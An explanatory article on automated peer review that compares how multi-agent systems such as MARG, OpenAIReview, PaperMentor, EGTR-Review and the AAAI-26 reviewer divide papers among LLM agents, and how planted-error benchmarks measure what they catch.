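# Splitting long research papers across multiple reviewer agents

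## Why a paper is divided among several agents

An automated reviewer is a program that reads a research paper and writes comments like those of a journal or conference referee. Older software did only parts of that job, such as predicting whether a conference would accept a paper. In the survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), Wu, Jiang and colleagues date the first credible machine reviews of full manuscripts to around 2023, when large language models became good enough to write them.

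The input is usually a PDF, and the output varies. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 write a review under four headings: significance and novelty, potential reasons for acceptance, potential reasons for rejection, and suggestions for improvement. D'Arcy, Hope and colleagues (2024), in *MARG*, wanted only a list of actionable comments, with no praise or grammar corrections. Both teams gave the model extracted text without images, so neither system had access to the figures.

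Liang and colleagues used a single pass, in which one model call receives the paper and writes the whole review. MARG, which D'Arcy and colleagues built, divides the work among several agents. An agent is one running instance of a language model with its own instructions and message history. In MARG, all the agents are the same model under different prompts. D'Arcy and colleagues point out that its "expert" agents have no more knowledge than the others.

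A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once, and it must hold the instructions, the paper and the finished review. A chunk is the portion of a paper that goes to one agent or one model call.

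### The 8,000-token limit

Researchers began dividing papers because whole papers did not fit in a model's context window. The version of GPT-4 that Liang and colleagues used had a window of 8,192 tokens for input and output combined. They reserved some of that for the instructions and the review, and filled the rest with the first 6,500 tokens of the paper: the title, abstract, figure and table captions, then as much of the main text as fit. They left out the remaining text.

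How much of a paper was cut depended on the field. Papers at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, averaged 5,841 tokens in the study's data, so the model received a typical one whole. Papers from the *Nature* family of journals averaged 12,444 tokens, and the model received a little over half of a typical one. Journals in that family often print the methods after the discussion, so the cut would tend to remove the pages a referee uses to check how the authors did the work.

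D'Arcy and colleagues faced the same limit at about the same time. They too had the 8,000-token version of GPT-4 and no access to the longer versions. They did not want to truncate the paper. They also decided against having the model summarise it piece by piece and then review the summaries, because a paper's shortcomings may lie in details that a summary would drop. Instead, they gave each chunk to a separate agent and let the agents exchange messages, which kept the full text in the system, divided among the agents.

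### When the whole paper fits

That limit no longer applies. *Context windows*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, lists a window of one million tokens for all the company's recent models and 200,000 for the older ones. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's page for its most capable model, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with up to 922,000 for input. By the 2023 averages, about seventy *Nature*-family papers would fit into one request.

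Ordinary papers no longer need to be split to fit into a model. The remaining argument for splitting them, which D'Arcy and colleagues were already making, is that a model that can accept a long text may still not use all of it well. On this view, an agent should get 4,000 tokens instead of 12,000 because it will read the 4,000 more carefully.

There is decent evidence that models perform worse on longer inputs. Anthropic warns that more context "isn't automatically better" and that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, a phenomenon known as "context rot". *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that performance can fall as the input grows even when the model retrieves everything relevant and the researchers have removed all distracting material. Shortening the input reduced the loss. This is about as much support for splitting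 a paper into chunks as a general experiment can give, though the study covered only five models and four tasks.

The size of the effect varies widely between models. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models answering questions about documents at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. At the longer length, the median model lost 10.4 percentage points of accuracy, three large Llama models lost more than 25, and one model lost nothing. But even the shorter input is more than twice the length of an average *Nature*-family paper, so the result matters more for a thesis or a paper with a long supplement than for an ordinary article.

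In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested models on inputs closer in length to a real paper. They used two recent language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, along with Jev, a model that can only choose among fixed options. On two of their benchmarks, accuracy fell as the input grew from 4,000 to 8,000 to 16,000 tokens. In one benchmark, they also located the sentence that held the answer to each question, and all three models did worst when that sentence was near the middle of the text. The middle of a research paper is roughly where the methods and the first results are.

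None of these experiments tests reviewing, because the model is given a question and so knows what to look for, while a reviewer has to notice flaws without that hint. A model that misses the answer to a direct question in the middle of 16,000 tokens will probably also miss a flaw there, but that is an inference, and the experiments don't show how large the loss would be.

*SCOUT* (2026), a paper on long-text understanding, reports that the leading models are now nearly perfect at finding a single sentence hidden in a long document, and that research has moved on to the harder problem of combining evidence from distant parts of a text. Much of peer review involves this harder problem, such as checking whether the table on page 9 supports the claim in the abstract. Splitting the paper into chunks gives each agent less to read, but it can also leave the claim with one agent and the table with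 another.

### Three changes that usually come together

The term "multi-agent" is often used for three largely unrelated changes to a system. An imaginary paper of 12,000 tokens describes an app that diagnoses disease in tomato plants from photographs of their leaves. One sentence in the methods section mentions that photographs of the same plant went into both the training set and the test set. This is a serious fault because the app may have learned to recognise individual plants, in which case the accuracy reported in the abstract is too high.

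**Splitting by text** means giving different agents different portions of the paper. Three agents each get 4,000 tokens and the same broad instruction to report anything wrong. The agent with the methods section has far less other material to read, so it is less likely to miss the sentence about the photographs.

**Splitting by concern** means giving each agent, or each stage of the process, a different kind of fault to look for, usually with the whole paper in view. Every agent now gets all 12,000 tokens of the paper. One checks only whether the experiments support the claims, and another checks only whether a reader could repeat the work. The agent checking the experiments has a reason to find out where the test photographs came from.

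**Using more computation** doesn't require dividing the paper. One way is to run the model five times, with the same general instruction and the whole paper each time, and pool the comments. Perhaps one run in five picks up the shared plants. Another way is to let the model reason for longer before it answers.

Splitting by text is a way to handle length, so it should become less useful as models get better at long inputs. A larger context window doesn't fix the problem that splitting by concern addresses, which is too many instructions in one prompt. In preliminary tests, D'Arcy and colleagues found that when they put detailed instructions for a sub-task into the coordinating agent's prompt, the agent often ignored parts of them. Moving the sub-task to a separate agent gave much better results.

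Extra computation can help even without dividing the work, which makes the other two changes hard to judge. Duan and colleagues ran three language models on the same questions, with and without reasoning before the answer. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by roughly six to nine points, but it added almost nothing on questions about long documents. Those questions are the most like reading a paper, so a reviewer may not gain as much. Still, a system of five agents has at least five chances to say something useful, so a fair comparison is with a single model given a similar amount of computation.

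At OpenAI's standard price for GPT-6 Astra, $10 per million input tokens, reading a 12,444-token paper once costs about 12 cents. Having five agents each read the whole paper costs about 62 cents, unless the provider stores the repeated text and charges less for it. Having three agents each read a third of the paper costs about 12 cents in total, plus the cost of any messages they send each other. Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, so if the agents write a lot, their output can soon cost more than the reading.

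MARG makes all three changes at once. It divides the text, uses specialists for experiments, clarity and impact, and makes many more model calls than a single pass. If such a system writes better reviews than one call to the same model, readers cannot tell from that result alone which changes to copy. Many later systems do not divide the text, or at least do not emphasize doing so. Most of the descriptions in Wu and colleagues' list of agent-based reviewers concern roles and stages. For example, one system has a planner, an investigator, a reviewer and a controller, while another checks novelty, then reviews along several dimensions, then checks the reliability of its own comments.

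### How researchers score a review

There is no agreed measure of a good review. Researchers use three rough ones.

The least expensive way to evaluate a machine review is to measure its overlap with human reviews. Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 extract the criticisms from the machine and human reviews of the same paper, then match those that made the same point. Precision is the share of the machine review's comments that match the human ones, and recall is the share of the human comments that the machine review finds. The two can differ widely. For the *Nature*-family papers, 57.55% of GPT-4's comments matched a comment from at least one human reviewer, but GPT-4's reviews included 11.39% of the points that only one human reviewer had raised.

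Overlap is a flawed measure because it uses human reviews as the answer key. A correct criticism that no referee made counts as a miss. Referees also don't agree much with each other. On the *Nature*-family papers, 28.58% of one reviewer's comments matched those of another, while GPT-4's figure against a single reviewer was 30.85%. Liang and colleagues took the similarity as a sign of quality, but it could also mean that the measure is crude, since GPT-4 reached a human level of overlap when given only about half of a typical paper.

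Ratings by authors or reviewers come closer to measuring what people want from a review. Liang and colleagues sent 308 researchers machine reviews of their own papers, and 57.4% rated the reviews helpful or very helpful. But ratings are expensive to collect, and raters disagree. The team also concedes that the 308, who were volunteers, were probably more interested in language models than most of their colleagues. For a study of missed errors, the main problem is that raters judge the comments in front of them, so an author who does not know that the paper contains a mistake cannot mark the review down for overlooking it.

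Planted errors avoid that problem, because a researcher who inserts a fault into a paper knows in advance what the review should report. Liang and colleagues left this for future work in 2023. D'Arcy and colleagues did it informally while adjusting their prompts. They deleted an entire section, or added a claim that the proposed method "achieves artificial general intelligence", and were surprised that the system often had trouble noticing. The test covers only the faults somebody thought of planting, so a reviewer could catch every one and still be poor at finding the mistakes that scientists really make. A missing section, for example, is not much like the shared tomato plants, a real mistake in a sentence that reads perfectly well.

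## How the text is cut and shared among agents

Where the paper is cut determines which agent reads the sentence about the shared tomato plants, and the rules for messages determine whether that information reaches any other agent. D'Arcy and colleagues published MARG's prompts along with its design, so readers can follow a paper through the system step by step. The 2026 designs differ from MARG in both where they cut the paper and their rules for messages.

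### Chunks and roles in MARG

MARG cuts the extracted text into chunks of 4,096 tokens, which leaves half of GPT-4's window for the agent's instructions, the messages it receives and its output. MARG cuts only between paragraphs, so no sentence is split across chunks. It also labels each paragraph with its number and section name. The labels show a worker agent with paragraphs 30 to 55 that much of the paper comes before its chunk and that paragraph 41, for example, is in the methods section.

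The agents work in groups, each with a leader and one worker per chunk. The groups that draft the comments also have one expert.

| Agent | Paper text it holds | Who receives its messages | What it keeps of a long discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | None | Everyone in the group | All its own messages, but not the older replies |
| Worker | One chunk | The leader | Its instructions and chunk, plus the three latest messages |
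| Expert | None | The leader | Everything |

The leader writes the comments without reading any of the paper, so it depends on what the workers report. The expert depends on what the leader passes on.

To ask a question, the leader writes "SEND MESSAGE:" followed by the text. The program delivers that text to all the other agents, collects a reply from each, and adds the replies to the leader's history before the leader writes again. Anything the leader wrote before the marker stays private. The leader cannot write to one agent alone. It can only name the intended recipient, and the others are instructed in their prompts to reply that the message doesn't concern them. The discussion ends when the leader produces an output with no message, and the program then asks for the final list of comments.

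Workers cannot start a conversation or write directly to each other. If worker 4 finds an abbreviation that is defined in worker 1's chunk, it can ask for the definition only when replying to the leader. The leader then has to broadcast the question, collect worker 1's answer and broadcast that too.

D'Arcy and colleagues tried to make up for this in the prompts. They told the workers to ask about terms they didn't know, and to say so whenever a broadcast contradicted their own chunk, even if the message was meant for another agent. They told the leader to write down, after each message, what sort of reply it expected, so it would follow up if the replies differed. Messages still went wrong fairly often, usually because the leader left out something the recipient needed.

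A long discussion can overflow a small context window, so the program deletes old messages in each round. Workers have the least room because the chunk takes up half of their window. The leader keeps its own messages because they tend to restate whatever mattered in the replies. After a few rounds, the leader's only record of a worker's early answer is its own paraphrase. The original sentence is still in the worker's chunk, but the leader can get it only by asking for it again.

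MARG runs three of these groups on every paper, each with its own full set of workers. In the experiments group, the leader gathers the paper's main claims from the workers and sends them to the expert, which designs experiments to test those claims. The leader then asks the workers which experiments the authors ran and compares them with the expert's. D'Arcy and colleagues added this step because, in early tests without an expert, the model could find some bad experiments but struggled to notice missing ones.

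The clarity group has a "highly curious" expert that keeps asking how things work. When the workers can't find an answer in the text, the question becomes a comment. The expert in the impact group is sceptical and looks for hidden assumptions. That group has no access to other literature, so it can only check how well the paper explains what is new. The groups never exchange messages, and the program joins their three lists of comments.

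### A 22,000-token paper in MARG

If a long appendix brought the tomato paper to 22,000 tokens, each group would need six workers (22,000 / 4,096 ≈ 5.4, rounded up). With a leader and an expert, each group would have eight agents, for a total of 24 across the three groups.

Worker 1 has the abstract, with its high accuracy figure. Worker 2 has the methods, including the sentence about the photographs. If all goes well, the experiments group connects them like this:

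1. The leader asks everyone for the paper's main claims, and worker 1 reports the accuracy figure.
2. The leader passes the claim to the expert, which replies that the test photographs should come from plants that the model never saw in training.
3. The leader asks everyone how the authors chose the test photographs.
4. Worker 2 reports that photographs of the same plant went into both sets.

The expert can suggest the right check without seeing any of the paper, since any careful experimenter would want separate plants. But worker 2 has no particular reason to mention the photographs until step 3, because the sentence about them looks like an ordinary detail of the method in its chunk. The exchange takes three broadcasts, and each broadcast in a group of eight produces seven replies, most of them useless.

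A log that D'Arcy and colleagues reproduce shows the same scattering in a real paper, also divided among six workers. The leader asked how the authors had set up their experiments on MiniImagenet, an image-recognition benchmark. Workers 1, 2 and 4 found nothing. Workers 3, 5 and 6 each found only part of the answer, even though worker 5's chunk had an entire section on the benchmark.

The 24 agents write only draft comments, and MARG then sends each one to a new group for refinement. These groups have no expert, so for the tomato paper each would have a leader and six workers. In D'Arcy and colleagues' tests, the first three groups together wrote an average of 18.3 comments per paper. Eighteen comments would require 18 new groups, or 126 more agents, for a total of 150.

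All 150 agents are the same model, and D'Arcy and colleagues' implementation made only one model call at a time. The system began as a way to fit one paper into a small context window, but each of its 21 groups needs its own copy of the paper. Together, the groups hold 462,000 tokens of paper text before any agent sends a message.

### Reading passages in order

Much of MARG's machinery exists to carry information between chunks. The simplest alternative is to carry none, and D'Arcy and colleagues built such a system as a baseline. Each chunk goes into a separate model call, which cannot request information from the others, and a final call merges the lists of comments.

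OpenAIReview is an open-source tool from a University of Chicago lab with no connection to OpenAI. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes its default method, "progressive". The program cuts the paper under review into passages of roughly equal length, and the model reviews them in order. With each passage, the model also receives the neighbouring passages and a running summary of the paper so far, covering notation, definitions, key equations, theorems, assumptions and claims. After each passage, a separate call adds any new content to the summary.

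Calls in this design pass information forward through the summary rather than through messages. A call near the end of the paper can check a symbol against a definition from the beginning only if the summary includes that definition, because the call can't see the full text of distant passages. A call near the beginning can't see the end at all, so the model can detect a conflict between pages 2 and 9 only when it reaches page 9. The model also has to process the passages in order, whereas MARG's workers could in principle all run at once.

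*AI-assisted Reviewing is Necessary and Should be Open* (Tan, 2026), the post that introduced the tool, compares this method with a simpler one called "local", which gives the model the neighbouring passages but no summary. On four papers, the local method matched 15.4% of the 52 reference comments from Refine, another AI reviewing tool, while the progressive method matched 25.0%. Tan credits the running summary with a dramatic improvement.

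The progressive method matched 13 of the 52 comments and the local method matched 8, even though the progressive method produced only 68 comments to the local method's 211. Before a final step merged its comments, the progressive method had 247 and matched 44.2% of the 52, so it also did much better at a similar volume. But it cost about $4 per paper instead of $1, and some of the gain may come from the extra computation. Tan also warns that the set of papers is very small.

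### One agent per section

Several newer systems use the meaningful divisions that authors have already made in their papers. *PaperMentor* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing tutor that leaves comments in Overleaf, an online editor for papers written in the LaTeX typesetting language. The tutor advises on presentation and leaves scientific soundness to reviewers, so it isn't a direct competitor to MARG, but the paper shows in unusual detail which agent gets which text.

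PaperMentor starts from the LaTeX source, where headings are marked. It merges the files into one and extracts the abstract and all the headings. A language model then assigns each lowest-level heading to one or more of seven areas: abstract, introduction, related work, methods, results, conclusion and appendix. For example, it assigns an experiments section to results and an ethics statement to the conclusion. The model also classifies the paper by type, such as dataset paper or position paper.

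Twelve agents then run at the same time:

- **Seven section agents**, one per area. Each gets its own part of the paper plus the abstract and introduction.
- **Two agents for the whole source**, one for writing style and one for LaTeX and mathematical formatting.
- **One agent for captions**, which gets only the figures and tables with their captions. Liu and colleagues class it with the two whole-source agents, but their list of what each agent reads gives it only this extract.
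- **Two agents set up for the particular paper**, one for its type and one for the conference or journal that the author has chosen. Both get the whole document.

Each agent also receives written advice on its subject from a library of more than 40 files. An agent whose share of the paper is too long passes smaller pieces to subagents. Liu and colleagues describe no messages between the twelve agents. The program first brings their comments together at the end, when it removes duplicates.

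Each section agent learns what the authors are trying to show from the abstract and introduction, whereas MARG's workers have to ask. In the tomato paper, the methods agent would see both the accuracy claim and the sentence about the photographs. It might still not object, because its job is to check how clearly the authors explain their method.

The methods agent can't see the results, and the results agent can't see the methods. If the methods section mentions 4,000 photographs and the results table adds up to 3,600, neither agent has both numbers. Four other agents have both, but Liu and colleagues assigned them to look at style, formatting, the conventions for that type of paper and the venue's requirements. Giving every agent the whole paper would help, but Liu and colleagues decided against it because of the cost.

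OpenAIReview also has a version that uses one sub-agent for each section of the paper, plus "cross-cutting" agents for matters that run through several sections. The tool's package page, ChicagoHAI's *OpenAIReview*, describes this version as a "deep-review skill", which is a set of instructions and scripts for Anthropic's Claude Code.

*OpenAI Review*, a page of Claude Code Skills for Academic Research, gives more of the steps in a third-party description of the skill based on the original. The program first splits the paper into sections and saves them in a working folder. The main agent reads the complete text, including appendices and tables, and writes a structured summary. It then plans and launches six to nine sub-agents in parallel, two or three of them cross-cutting, depending on the paper. A section sub-agent may get one major section or a group of related ones.

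The sub-agents report to the main agent, which combines their findings once all of them have finished, so they can't build on one another's work. The limits on what a section sub-agent can see are less clear than in MARG. It is assigned a section, but the rest of the paper is in a folder on the same computer, so it may be kept to that section more by its instructions than by restricted access.

In both this skill and MARG, one agent is in charge and others read parts of the paper. Here, the main agent has also read the whole paper, so it can choose cross-cutting checks that suit the paper and may notice when a sub-agent wrongly reports that something is missing. MARG's leader would have to broadcast a question to the other agents. This skill needs a model that can take in the whole paper, which D'Arcy and colleagues did not have.

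Another open-source reviewer, coarse, follows a similar plan. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, one agent forms an overview of the paper while others review the sections in parallel. Sections with a lot of mathematics get an additional proof check, and a final editing step filters the combined comments.

### Sending a bad cut back

In all these systems, an agent has to make do with the text it gets. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EGTR-Review*, let one agent complain about the cut. Their system passes the fragments of a paper along a line of five agents, each with a different job:

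1. The **Structure Parser** cuts the paper using section headings, paragraph boundaries, formulas and limits on length. It labels each fragment with its position.
2. The **Key Element Extractor** picks out things like methods, datasets and claims from each fragment, and writes a search query.
3. The **Evidence Retriever** uses the query to search for related papers, keeps at most three, and labels how strongly they support or contradict the fragment.
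4. The **Verification Reasoner** examines each fragment in light of that label. If the search found nothing, it checks the fragment's own logic and experiments.
5. The **Review Synthesizer** receives all the fragments, evidence and reasoning, and writes the review.

The extractor can send a fragment back to the parser if it is too long, contains several separate claims or breaks off mid-thought. The parser then cuts it again or merges it with another. Suppose a cut separates "we photographed each plant six times" from "and divided the photographs at random into training and test sets". A reviewer needs both halves to see the fault, which is that photographs of the same plant can end up in both sets. A fixed cut would leave the halves apart, but the extractor can notice that the first is incomplete and ask the parser to merge them.

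The third agent can similarly ask the second for a better search query. These are the only two requests that an agent can send to an earlier one, and each is limited to two rounds. Qiu and colleagues deliberately ruled out open-ended debate. Unlike MARG's leader, no agent here can ask about a distant fragment. The Review Synthesizer is the first agent whose job is to combine all the fragments, so the abstract and the methods can't be connected until that stage.

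To see how much each part contributed, Qiu and colleagues removed the parts one at a time and had three language models score the resulting reviews from 1 to 10. Without the parser, the overall score fell from 8.60 to 8.05, and the score for how easily a reader could trace comments back to the paper fell from 8.45 to 7.45. The second drop is expected, since the parser supplies the position labels. Removing only the backward requests lowered the overall score more, to 7.82.

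That last test removed both kinds of request at once, so it doesn't show that re-cutting the text matters more than cutting it well in the first place. Much of the benefit probably came from the better search queries, because a system with no parser can't re-cut the text either, and it lost less.

Qiu and colleagues cut papers because small models have trouble with long inputs, a reason that would have been familiar in 2023. They use the five agents to train a small model that does the last two jobs at a lower cost. They trained it on sequences of at most 4,096 tokens, the same size as MARG's chunks. Million-token windows have removed the limit for people who can pay for the largest models, but it still applies to anyone who wants to run a cheap one.

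### Cuts by length and cuts by section

Liu and colleagues measured each section's share of the text in a sample of papers, mostly ICLR submissions. The appendix accounted for 49.9%. If the 22,000-token tomato paper had the same proportions, with its sections in the usual order, the two kinds of cut would divide it as follows.

| Section | Tokens in the section | Cut by length, as in MARG | Tokens its PaperMentor agent reads |
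|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 550 | Worker 1 | 2,900 |
| Introduction | 2,300 | Worker 1 | 2,900 |
| Related work | 1,200 | Worker 1 | 4,000 |
| Methods | 2,500 | Worker 2 | 5,300 |
| Results | 3,600 | Workers 2 and 3 | 6,500 |
| Conclusion | 800 | Worker 3 | 3,700 |
| Appendix | 11,000 | Workers 3 to 6 | 13,800 |

Cutting the text by length keeps every worker's share at about 4,000 tokens or less, which is the point of splitting if models read short texts more carefully. But where the cuts fall doesn't depend on the content. The results are split between two chunks, so a table could go to worker 2 and the paragraph that interprets it to worker 3. Three of the six workers get only appendix text.

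Splitting the paper by section keeps the results together but divides the reading very unevenly. The appendix agent has almost five times as much to read as the abstract agent, unless it passes some of it to subagents. The appendix agent's share is longer than an average *Nature*-family paper in Liang and colleagues' study, so the split has not shortened the reading for this part of the paper.

How the text is divided among agents also affects which parts receive the most comments. The appendix received 8.4% of PaperMentor's comments, while the methods, with 11.3% of the text, received 24.5%. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the system concentrates on the important parts. That may be true, but a system with one agent for the methods and one for an appendix four times as long would tend to produce this pattern anyway. Having few comments on the appendix is probably fine for a writing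 tutor but more worrying in a search for errors, because authors often put proofs and experimental details there.

PaperMentor also divides the text less than its number of agents suggests. For this paper, the seven section agents would read about 39,000 tokens in total, while the four agents that get the whole document would read 88,000, more than two thirds of the combined reading.

Splitting a paper by section requires finding the sections and identifying what each one is for. This is easy with LaTeX source and a heading like "Methods". It is harder with text extracted from a PDF, or with a paper that describes its data under the heading "A season in the greenhouse". If the model assigns that section to the wrong area, an agent with the wrong instructions reads it. Splitting by length avoids this error because every agent gets the same instructions. Using headings first and length as a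 fallback, as EGTR-Review and PaperMentor do, is a sensible compromise for long sections, but it doesn't solve the problem of misleading headings.

None of these teams ran the same system with both kinds of cut. The closest comparison is Nguyen and colleagues' test with planted errors, which included OpenAIReview's default method, which splits papers into equal passages, and 'coarse, which assigns agents to sections. With the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, OpenAIReview caught 55.8% of the errors and 'coarse caught 20.7%. OpenAIReview also had a large lead with the other three models they tried on both systems.

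This is weak evidence for cutting by length. OpenAIReview keeps a running summary and coarse has an editing step that discards comments, and either could affect the results more than where the text is cut. Tan, who launched OpenAIReview, also co-wrote the benchmark. A fair test would keep the prompts, the model and the merging step the same and change only where the text is cut.

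## Agents that read the whole paper for one kind of fault

A system that assigns each agent or stage one kind of fault doesn't have to cut up the paper, so each one has the pages it needs. Its usefulness depends on whether a narrower instruction makes the model find more faults on those pages.

### Why a narrow instruction might find more

D'Arcy and colleagues gave MARG its expert agents because the leader seemed overloaded with instructions. This was an impression from early tests on a 2023 model, and they gave no numbers to support it. Later teams have had the same worry about much stronger models. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) say in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that they gave the AAAI-26 conference's AI reviewer a series of separate prompts partly to reduce overload.

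Overload may be only part of the explanation, because a narrow question also changes what a model treats as worth reporting. The sentence about the shared tomato plants, for example, looks routine to a model that isn't checking the test data.

A general review also has limited space. It has to cover novelty, experiments and writing in a page or two, so the model might notice a fault but leave it out because it is only the eighth most important. A stage that writes only about experiments has room to include it. If space were the main problem, asking a single agent for a longer review would work about as well as adding agents.

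MARG offers a little evidence that specialisation matters more than the number of agents. D'Arcy and colleagues tested a multi-agent version with a general prompt and no experts, and it matched fewer of the human reviewers' comments than a single-agent version with nearly the same prompt. The version with specialised groups matched the most.

Someone has to choose the concerns, and no agent looks for faults that fall outside them. D'Arcy and colleagues started from the ICLR reviewer guidelines, which cover clarity, technical correctness, experimental rigor, reproducibility and novelty, and grouped these criteria into three concerns.

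### The AAAI-26 review system

The largest use of this approach so far was at AAAI-26, the 2026 edition of a major artificial intelligence conference. Biswas and colleagues built a system that reviewed all 22,977 papers that reached full review in the main track. Each paper got one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human reviews. The AI review gave no score or recommendation and didn't replace a human reviewer. The reviews took less than a day in total and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

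The system used OpenAI's GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. In early tests, the model misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF, so the team gave every stage both the PDF and a plain-text version with the mathematics in LaTeX. The model's 400,000-token context window left plenty of space for the accumulated notes.

Five stages examined each paper in a fixed order:

| Stage | What the prompt tells the model to examine | Tool |
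|---|---|---|
| Story | The problem, the claimed gap in earlier work, the contribution, and whether the evidence supports the main story | None |
| Presentation | Clarity, organisation and readability | None |
| Evaluations | Baselines, datasets, metrics, statistics and reproducibility | Code interpreter |
| Correctness | Equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables | Code interpreter |
| Significance | Novelty and missing comparisons, judged against published work | Web search |

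The code interpreter lets the model run short Python programs. For the tomato paper, the model could use one to add up the photographs in the results table and get 3,600, although the methods section reports 4,000. For web searches, the model had instructions to ignore preprints and other work that had not been peer reviewed.

Each of these stages receives the prompts and results of all the stages before it, so the significance stage starts with four sets of findings. The stages are not independent agents, because they share one growing message history instead of each having its own. The system is closer to a single reviewer working through five assignments. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) calls it a "multi-step workflow", which is a better description than "multi-agent".

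Running the stages in sequence lets later stages build on earlier findings. If the story stage reports that the tomato paper's main claim rests on one accuracy figure, the evaluations stage can go straight to how the authors obtained it, which takes several broadcasts in MARG. But if the story stage wrongly reports that the authors tested on new plants, every later stage starts with that error in its notes. Information also moves in only one direction through these five stages, so the story stage can't revise its findings after the correctness stage discovers that the totals disagree.

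In three further steps, the model drafts the review, criticises the draft against the paper and revises it, bringing the total to eight steps per paper. Afterwards, a smaller model, o4-mini, screened the reviews for problems such as revealed author identities or offensive language, and people inspected the reviews it flagged.

The team also checked 1,356 citations in a random sample of 100 reviews with a commercial detection tool, then inspected the flagged ones by hand. They found one error, a real paper attributed to the wrong venue. People often complained that earlier language models invented references, so this is a good result for the web search.

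### 783 planted errors

Just over half of survey respondents found the AAAI-26 reviews useful, but a survey can't measure how many errors the system missed. To measure this, Biswas and colleagues built a benchmark called SPECS, after the initials of the five stages. They started with 120 papers accepted by the previous year's conference that had LaTeX source available. Almost a third were on game theory and economics, so the set probably contains more proofs than the same number of papers from a typical machine learning conference.

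A newer model, GPT-5.4, planted the errors. It received a paper's source and a description and examples of one type of fault. It had to quote the lines it would change, write the replacement, and explain why a reviewer should catch the error. A program accepted the edit only if the quoted lines matched the file and the altered paper still compiled. This produced 783 altered papers with one planted error each, an average of between six and seven versions of each original.

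The team ran each altered paper through the whole system and saved the output of every stage. As a baseline, they also generated a review of each paper from a single prompt. This produced seven texts per paper (five stage reports, a final review and the baseline review), for a total of 5,481 texts to judge.

A language model judged which errors were caught. It counted an error only if the text explicitly identified that specific error and the model could point to the passage. Two people checked 40 of these judgements and agreed that all but one were correct.

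| Type of error | Number planted | Single prompt | Matching stage | Final review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35.3% | 66.7% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 173 | 41.6% | 52.0% | 56.6% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 51.6% | 67.3% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61.1% | 69.4% | 76.4% |
| Significance | 154 | 26.0% | 53.2% | 44.8% |
| All | 783 | 42.9% | 61.4% | 63.9% |

The "matching stage" column gives the share of story errors that the story stage caught, and so on for the other error types. In total, the single prompt caught 336 of the 783 errors, the matching stages caught 481, and the final review caught 500. The final review can catch more errors than the matching stage because it draws on all five stages. It caught fewer significance errors than the significance stage did, because some that the stage had found never reached the final review.

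The gains from a matching stage vary widely and are largest for story and significance errors, where the single prompt did worst. For correctness errors, the gain was about eight points, and Biswas and colleagues could not rule out chance (p = 0.058). A model given a general request for a review apparently already looks for wrong equations, but it seems much less likely to check whether the evidence supports the paper's story.

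Presentation errors also showed a small gain. D'Arcy and colleagues had trouble with their clarity group too, and suggested that a model may miss what confuses a human reader. For example, people want a term defined before it appears, but a model that takes in the whole document at once may not need the definition to come first. If this explanation is right, a more focused instruction can help only to a limited extent.

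The planted errors varied in quality. Two people looked at a random sample of 35 and agreed that 22 were faults a reviewer should raise and nine were too minor to mention. They disagreed about the other four. Both people accepted six of the seven correctness errors in the sample, but only three of seven each for presentation and significance. A system that complains about everything would therefore get credit for raising some errors that a sensible referee would leave out.

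SPECS also measures only recall. It doesn't count false or trivial comments, so a long, fussy review has an advantage over a short one with good judgement. The improvement from 43% to 64% is large and almost certainly real, but it doesn't show that the longer process produces better reviews overall.

### What each stage catches

Biswas and colleagues also scored all five stages on all five types of error, and they present the results as a matrix with a row for each type of error and a column for each stage. For example, the cell for story errors and the correctness stage gives the share of story errors that the correctness stage caught. A row can add up to more than 100% because several stages can catch the same error.

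The diagonal of the matrix repeats the "matching stage" figures above: 66.7% for story, 52.0% for presentation, 67.3% for evaluations, 69.4% for correctness and 53.2% for significance. Each is the highest figure in its row, meaning that the matching stage caught more errors of that type than any other stage did.

This is better evidence for narrow instructions than the totals are. All five stages use the same model on the same paper, and the story stage caught the most story errors even though it comes first and has no earlier findings to build on. If repeated reading were the whole explanation, the later stages should do best on every kind of error.

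However, a stage may not report everything it notices. The correctness stage might recognise a story error but not report it, because its prompt is about equations or because the story stage has already reported the problem. The matrix therefore shows that instructions strongly affect what a stage reports, but it is weaker evidence about what the model can notice.

### Focus, tools, repetition and computation

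The final review differs from the single-prompt review in at least four ways. The model had narrower instructions and tools, it went over the paper repeatedly, and it did far more computation. SPECS tests these changes only in combination, so its results don't show how much each one contributed to the 21-point difference.

The story stage ran in one step, much like the single-prompt baseline, with no tools and no earlier findings to read. It caught 102 of the 153 story errors, while the baseline caught 54. This is probably the best evidence in the study that focus helps by itself. The code interpreter did not give the correctness stage an obvious advantage. The significance stage had web search and four earlier reports to draw on, so their effects can't be separated from the effect of focus.

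Even the story comparison has problems. Biswas and colleagues withheld the system's exact prompts so that authors could not write papers to exploit them. They describe the baseline only as a single review prompt without intermediate stages, and don't say whether it had the tools. If the baseline prompt didn't mention the paper's story, adding a sentence about it might recover much of the difference. The planted errors also belong to the same five categories as the stages, so each stage was searching for roughly the type of fault the benchmark contained. Errors from a category the designers had not thought of would be a harder test.

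Extra computation is the main rival explanation. If a second run of the single prompt caught 43% of the errors independently of the first, the two runs together would catch about 67%, which is more than the full system did. Real runs would catch fewer, because the model is likely to miss the same errors again. But the system has eight steps, so a fair comparison would combine the comments from something like eight runs of the single prompt. Biswas and colleagues do not report such a test.

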